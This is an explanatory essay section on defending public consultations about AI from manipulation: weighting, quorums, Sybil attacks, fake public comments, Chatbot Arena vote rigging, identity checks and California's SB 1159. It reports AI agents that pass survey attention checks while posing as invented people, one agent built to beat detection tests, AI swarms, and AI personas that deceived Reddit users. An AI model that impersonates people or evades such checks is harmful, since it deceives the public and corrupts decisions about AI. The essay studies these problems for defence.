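The usual way to correct an unbalanced group of respondents is to weight them to match the population. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the responses. Suppose heavy users of AI make up 20% of a country but send 9,500 of the 10,000 responses to a consultation. Each heavy user gets a weight of 20/95, or about 0.21, and each of the other 500 people gets a weight of 80/5, or 16.

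Reweighting the responses stops heavy users from dominating, but it gives 500 of the 10,000 respondents 80% of the total weight. The full set of responses is then only about as statistically precise as 780 equally weighted ones. Those 500 people may also be unusual, since they don't use AI much but cared enough to answer a consultation about it. If ten members of a faction got into this group, they would have 1.6% of the total weight, compared with 0.1% if all responses counted equally.

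A 2016 American poll by the *Los Angeles Times* and the University of Southern California gave one young Black man in Illinois up to 30 times the weight of the average respondent, because the panel included few people like him. He supported Donald Trump, and *The New York Times* found that he alone could move the national result by about a percentage point.

Weighting also corrects only for traits the convener measures. If the 1% faction in the city vote included people of every age and level of education, weighting by age and education would leave its 50-vote win almost unchanged. Choosing participants by lottery limits the faction much better, because its members can't invite themselves. Bridging would stop the faction from winning alone, but might let it block what everyone else wants.

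A quorum deals with low turnout by requiring a minimum number of votes. The city vote drew 9,950 people, so a quorum of 10,000, or 10% of 100,000, would have stopped the ban. But a turnout quorum gives opponents a reason to stay at home. Suppose a proposal needs a turnout of 300,000, and 280,000 supporters and 40,000 opponents are willing to vote. The opponents would lose by seven to one if they voted, but they can win by staying at home because turnout would then fall short. In June 2025, Italian opponents of five referendums on labour law and citizenship encouraged people to abstain. Each proposal won a majority of the votes cast, but none took effect because turnout was about 30% and the law required more than half.

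Requiring a minimum number of yes votes is better, because opponents then gain nothing by abstaining. If the ban in the city needed support from 5% of residents, or 50,000 people, the faction's 10,000 members couldn't pass it alone even if they all voted. The threshold must also be realistic, because one far above normal participation would prevent anyone from changing the existing policy, as Facebook's did.

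With either kind of quorum, the convener has to decide beforehand what happens if too few people vote. In a vote on releasing a new AI model, a failed quorum could count as permission, and the developer would then benefit from public indifference. Alternatively, the developer could be required to wait until enough people approve, which would give it a strong reason to get people to vote.

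## Can fake participants and rigged votes be kept out?

Weights, lotteries and quorums can hold back a motivated minority only if the convener can tell one person from another. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants. The computer scientist John Douceur described the attack in 2002 and showed that a network can't realistically rule it out unless a central authority vouches for each participant's identity.

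### One person, many votes

In quadratic voting, the number of credits needed is the square of the number of votes cast, so one person with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on an issue. An attacker who splits those credits among 100 false identities can cast 100 votes. If the convener gives every account its own 100 credits, the attacker can cast 1,000.

| Voting rule | Votes with one identity | Votes with 100 identities |
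|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 1 | 100 |
| Quadratic, 100 credits to divide among them | 10 | 100 |
| Quadratic, 100 credits each | 10 | 1,000 |
| One vote per token, 100 tokens to divide among them | 100 | 100 |

Token voting escapes the problem only because it counts money instead of people.

Fake participants can also defeat bridging. In the earlier Polis example with 1,000 participants, Statement 2 won because 70% of the small group of 100 supported it, compared with 20% for Statement 1. Suppose an attacker adds 100 fake accounts, one in eleven of the new total, and the software places them all in the small group. If they all support Statement 1 and oppose Statement 2, support in the small group becomes 60% for Statement 1 and 35% for Statement 2. Statement 1's score rises from 0.18 to 0.54 and Statement 2's falls from 0.49 to about 0.25, so Statement 1 wins.

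Software has been able to open accounts for decades, but making those accounts behave like different people used to take staff. If a worker paid $15 an hour needs ten minutes to write an original comment, 20,000 comments cost $50,000. A language model can write that many for perhaps $200 or less, and give each supposed author a different life story and different spelling mistakes.

### Fabricated public comments

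American agencies must invite public comment on most new rules. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that submitted about 8.5 million comments in real people's names for $4.2 million, or roughly 50 cents each. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal submitted 7.7 million under invented names. In 2023 New York fined some of the companies that had helped with the industry's campaign. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) criticized the fines as far too lenient.

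Most of the fake comments on the net neutrality repeal were crude enough to filter out. Ryan Singel of Stanford picked out about 800,000 comments that matched no form letter or template, and 99.7% of them opposed the repeal. This kind of filter works only when fake comments share wording, and a language model can easily word each one differently.

By 2025, campaigners had AI tools. In June of that year, the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles area voted 7 to 5 against a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing it. Items on the authority's agenda usually draw a handful of comments. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, the opposing comments came through CiviClick, a platform that advertises itself as AI-powered.

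The authority's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages. With so few replies, the true share of unauthorised messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the people who replied were typical. Nobody has established what the AI did, and it may only have varied the wording of letters that real people agreed to send. Matt Klink, the consultant behind the campaign, said it gave people an easy way to voice their concerns and that almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge the rules in court. Insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board, but this doesn't show that they decided the vote. CleanTechnica (2026) reported in March that state lawmakers had asked California's attorney general to investigate.

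A similar campaign targeted the San Francisco Bay Area's air authority, and one resident said of a letter in their name, "This was forged." The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), covers this case and a British service called Objector, which uses AI to write residents' objections to building projects. Objector's customers are real people who do object, so the service supports organised campaigning rather than a Sybil attack, although an overworked planning office might not notice the difference.

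Comments can also be fake without any sign of AI. In August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a Trump administration rule on retirement savings. The comments followed five templates and gave no contact details, and some of the people named in them were dead. Reporters tried to reach dozens of the people named, and in five cases those people or their families denied sending anything, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026).

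Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the comment counts on the federal government's comment site, because it let people state how many others they spoke for and added that number to the total. When Marcum and Haddad tested this, the count for one rule rose from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Journalists had reported about 500,000 comments on a rule about government grants, but the site had posted only 164,654. A maintenance order for one model of aircraft showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. The government has fixed the form but has not corrected the old totals.

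Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that American law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and puts more emphasis on what the comments argue. A thousand copies of a bad argument should therefore count for no more than one. Fake comments do the most damage when officials or journalists treat the number of comments as a vote count.

### AI agents that answer surveys

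Surveys can be a better guide to public opinion than open comments, but AI agents can answer them too. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested whether an agent could pass as a person. The agent played invented people, each with an age, income, education and home state, and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. It also adjusted its answers to each character's education, naming 30% of state capitals correctly when playing people who hadn't finished high school and 95.5% when playing people with postgraduate degrees. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 election, because the candidates were so close.

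An attacker doesn't need a leading model to fake survey responses. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) had three small, freely available models take a mock survey 600 times in total on a single computer. All three passed every attention check on both pages of questions.

To measure how often AI agents answer real surveys, researchers need tests that agents fail and people pass. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that best distinguished the two groups. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was not clearly different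 from the in-person rate, to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

Respondents who failed these tests also rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical, with an average of 2.47 compared with 1.04 for those who passed. This is only one question, but it suggests that fake respondents could distort survey results about AI in particular.

A Prolific-funded study found less of a problem, flagging fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and hadn't let outsiders check its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Zhang and colleagues had no such tie to declare and also found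 little of the problem on some platforms, so the Prolific-funded study is probably right about those platforms for now.

Real people who get a chatbot to write their answers are a separate problem. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on one major platform had done this for open-ended questions, and that AI-written answers were more alike than those people wrote themselves.

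Zhang and colleagues also asked independent experts to build agents that could beat their tests. The tests caught all six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That loss should deter people who fill in surveys for money, but not somebody who wants to influence a decision about AGI. Ten thousand such responses would cost about $62,000, a tiny fraction of what the AI industry's political networks spent on the 2026 elections.

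### Personas that work together

Fake participants can persuade real ones as well as vote. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a shared aim with little human supervision. The agents vary what they write, adjust to people's reactions and can work across several sites. Because people partly judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, a swarm could make a fringe view look as if it had support from every side and so win over real people, who would pass any identity check.

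Online propaganda has often had less effect than people feared. Schroeder and colleagues note that during Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI could make such campaigns cheaper and better targeted, but *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds no proof yet that anyone has widely deployed fully autonomous swarms.

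Some evidence suggests that AI personas can go unnoticed in a real discussion. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted over 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum under invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. The moderators found out when the researchers told them. Users were furious, and the researchers agreed not to publish the results.

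Foreign groups have already used AI to take part covertly in the American debate about AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) shows a doctored picture of a data centre that a probably fake account posted on X, and describes invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants. OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits if people suspect those who oppose them of being foreign agents. Its reports are evidence that somebody tried to influence the debate, but not that the millions of Americans who oppose data centres got their views this way.

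OpenAI also banned accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The campaign had only a small following, according to Fortune (2026).

### How few votes move Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, public votes already influence what AI companies build. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the website in 2023. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking using the Bradley–Terry model, which is also common in preference training. Developers advertise high rankings, which gives them a reason to build models that win votes.

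Moving a model up one place on a leaderboard takes fewer than 1,000 false votes, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). Moving the fifth-place model up four places would take 3,127 votes, but moving the lowest-ranked model in the study up four places would take only 381, because models with fewer votes are easier to move.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) estimates that the simplest attack needs far more votes, over 10,000 to raise a low-ranked model one place and over 20,000 for a high-ranked one. The two studies seem to count votes differently. With more than 190 models on the site, each appears in only about 1% of comparisons, so about 200 of those 20,000 votes would involve the model being promoted. The vote-rigging study also found strategies that needed only hundreds of votes. Both studies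 estimated the effects without rigging the public ranking, and neither shows that a developer has cheated this way.

The site's operators worked with the researchers on the first study. They already limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users, and they began adding logins and another test for bots. Logins make false votes harder to cast, but they put off honest visitors who don't want an account.

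A developer can also gain an advantage from honest votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh, Sara Hooker and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 model versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions can choose to publish only the best score. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, so the developer can climb the ranking without improving its models.

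The operators replied that the study contained errors and that their policy on private testing was public and open to any developer. They also argued that testing helps developers learn what people like, and that new votes after a model's release correct a lucky score. New votes do correct it if the published score comes to depend mainly on them, but by then the developer may already have received publicity for the lucky score.

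Llama 4 caused a more obvious problem in April 2025, when a version that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place on the leaderboard but Meta released a different version to the public. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, changed their policy to prevent a repeat, and added the public version, which ranked around 32nd. Even blocking every fake voter would not have helped, because real visitors had preferred the chattier model, much as ChatGPT's users had approved of flattering responses.

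The operators have since turned the project into a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, including some that it ranks. That is a good reason for outsiders to audit its votes.

### Checking who is real

An identity check that accepts each passport once stops an attacker from inventing a thousand people, but not from paying a thousand real people for their accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people traded Mechanical Turk worker numbers. A passport also doesn't show who wrote an answer. Prolific advertises participants with checked identities, but *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study there copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Some of them may have had innocent reasons.

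Identity checks also exclude the roughly 800 million people who have no official proof of identity, and they create records that someone can steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos through a contractor. A stolen list linking names to opinions on the government's AI policy could be much more dangerous in a country that punishes dissent.

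Cryptography can separate the identity check from the vote. David Chaum's blind signatures, from the early 1980s, work like an envelope lined with carbon paper. A voter writes a random number on a slip and seals it inside. An official checks the voter's passport and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip. The voter takes out the slip and submits it anonymously with a vote. The convener accepts each signed number only once, so it knows that each vote came from a different verified person but not which one, although a voter could still sell the slip.

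Proof-of-personhood schemes are meant to show that each account belongs to a different person without recording who that person is. The best known, World, scans people's irises and checks that the same iris hasn't enrolled before. By mid-2025 it had enrolled about 12 million people, or 0.15% of the world's population. Regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting iris data, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete what it had collected there. World says it doesn't keep the images. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World, so it would have a conflict of interest if a convener used it to decide who could vote on OpenAI's next model.

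If members can't pass their invitations to others, invitation-only panels are among the best defences against Sybil attacks, because false accounts don't receive invitations by post. Meeting in person also keeps out AI agents, though not paid supporters. In 2017 and 2018, a contractor for the energy company Entergy got a firm to hire actors, who attended public meetings in New Orleans and posed as residents in favour of a new power plant. Most earned about $60 each. A lottery would have kept out nearly all of them, because the firm couldn't have chosen who was invited.

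Anomaly detection looks for accounts that behave too much like one another or too little like people. At the error rate Zhang and colleagues found, it could wrongly exclude many real participants. If 1% of a million participants are AI agents and the tests catch them all, the tests will also flag about 24,000 real people, or 70% of everyone flagged. Tests that measure typing might be especially unfair to people who dictate or use translation software. Schroeder and colleagues add that genuine campaigns often come in sudden, coordinated bursts, much like fake ones.

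Detection also works best when attackers don't know the tests, so Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing them. A convener that relied on such tests couldn't fully publish its rules for excluding people. It could let an independent auditor inspect the tests and give anyone it excluded a quick way to appeal, perhaps by telephone.

### California's SB 1159

Governments can also make fake participation illegal. California's governor signed SB 1159 on September 30, 2026, after the Assembly passed it 74 to 0 and the Senate agreed to the final version 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) says that AI systems don't count as people who may take part in government under several state laws on records, meetings and regulation. It also forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a human submitted something to a government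 agency. People can still use AI to help them take part, as long as they do so about as often as an ordinary person would.

Before the bill passed, Weinberg (2026) argued in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking* that its statement of principle mattered however hard it was to enforce. The Assembly committee noted that no agency was treating AI systems as people, so it was unclear what the bill would change. The law is also hard to enforce. It lets agencies use detection tools that AI companies must provide, but by the committee's account those tools have to cover images, audio and video, while most public comments are text.

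Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias, and the groups feared that officials would question commenters about their identity or dismiss unwelcome comments as AI. The final law protects people who use AI themselves, but this addresses only part of the objection because officials still have to judge whether a commenter is a real person.

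SB 1159 also leaves large gaps. It doesn't cover fake comments written without AI, and it applies to dealings with government, not to a consultation by OpenAI or Anthropic. A company could write similar rules into its terms of use, but foreign attackers would probably ignore them.

| Defence | What it stops | Whom it excludes | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Invented people | People without documents, or afraid to show them | High, unless the check is separate from the vote |
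| Proof of personhood | Invented people and repeat enrolment | People who live far from a scanner or refuse a scan | Biometric data, even if the account is anonymous |
| Invitation-only panels | Mass enrolment by attackers | Everyone who isn't invited, and often homeless people | The organiser knows members' names and addresses |
| In-person meetings | AI agents and one person attending as many | Carers, shift workers, and people who can't travel | Other participants see who attends |
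| Anomaly detection | Careless or repetitive fakes | Real people who behave unusually | Monitoring of typing and other behaviour |
| Laws such as SB 1159 | Some AI fakery by people within reach of a court | Nobody directly, but it may deter anonymous speakers | Depends on how officials check |

A convener can apply different checks at different stages. It could let anyone submit arguments anonymously, because a good argument is useful whoever wrote it, and publish no total that journalists could mistake for a vote. A panel recruited by lottery could then meet in person to consider the arguments and vote. An attacker could still flood the open stage to bury good arguments, so the convener would need to group duplicates and have people read a random sample of the rest.
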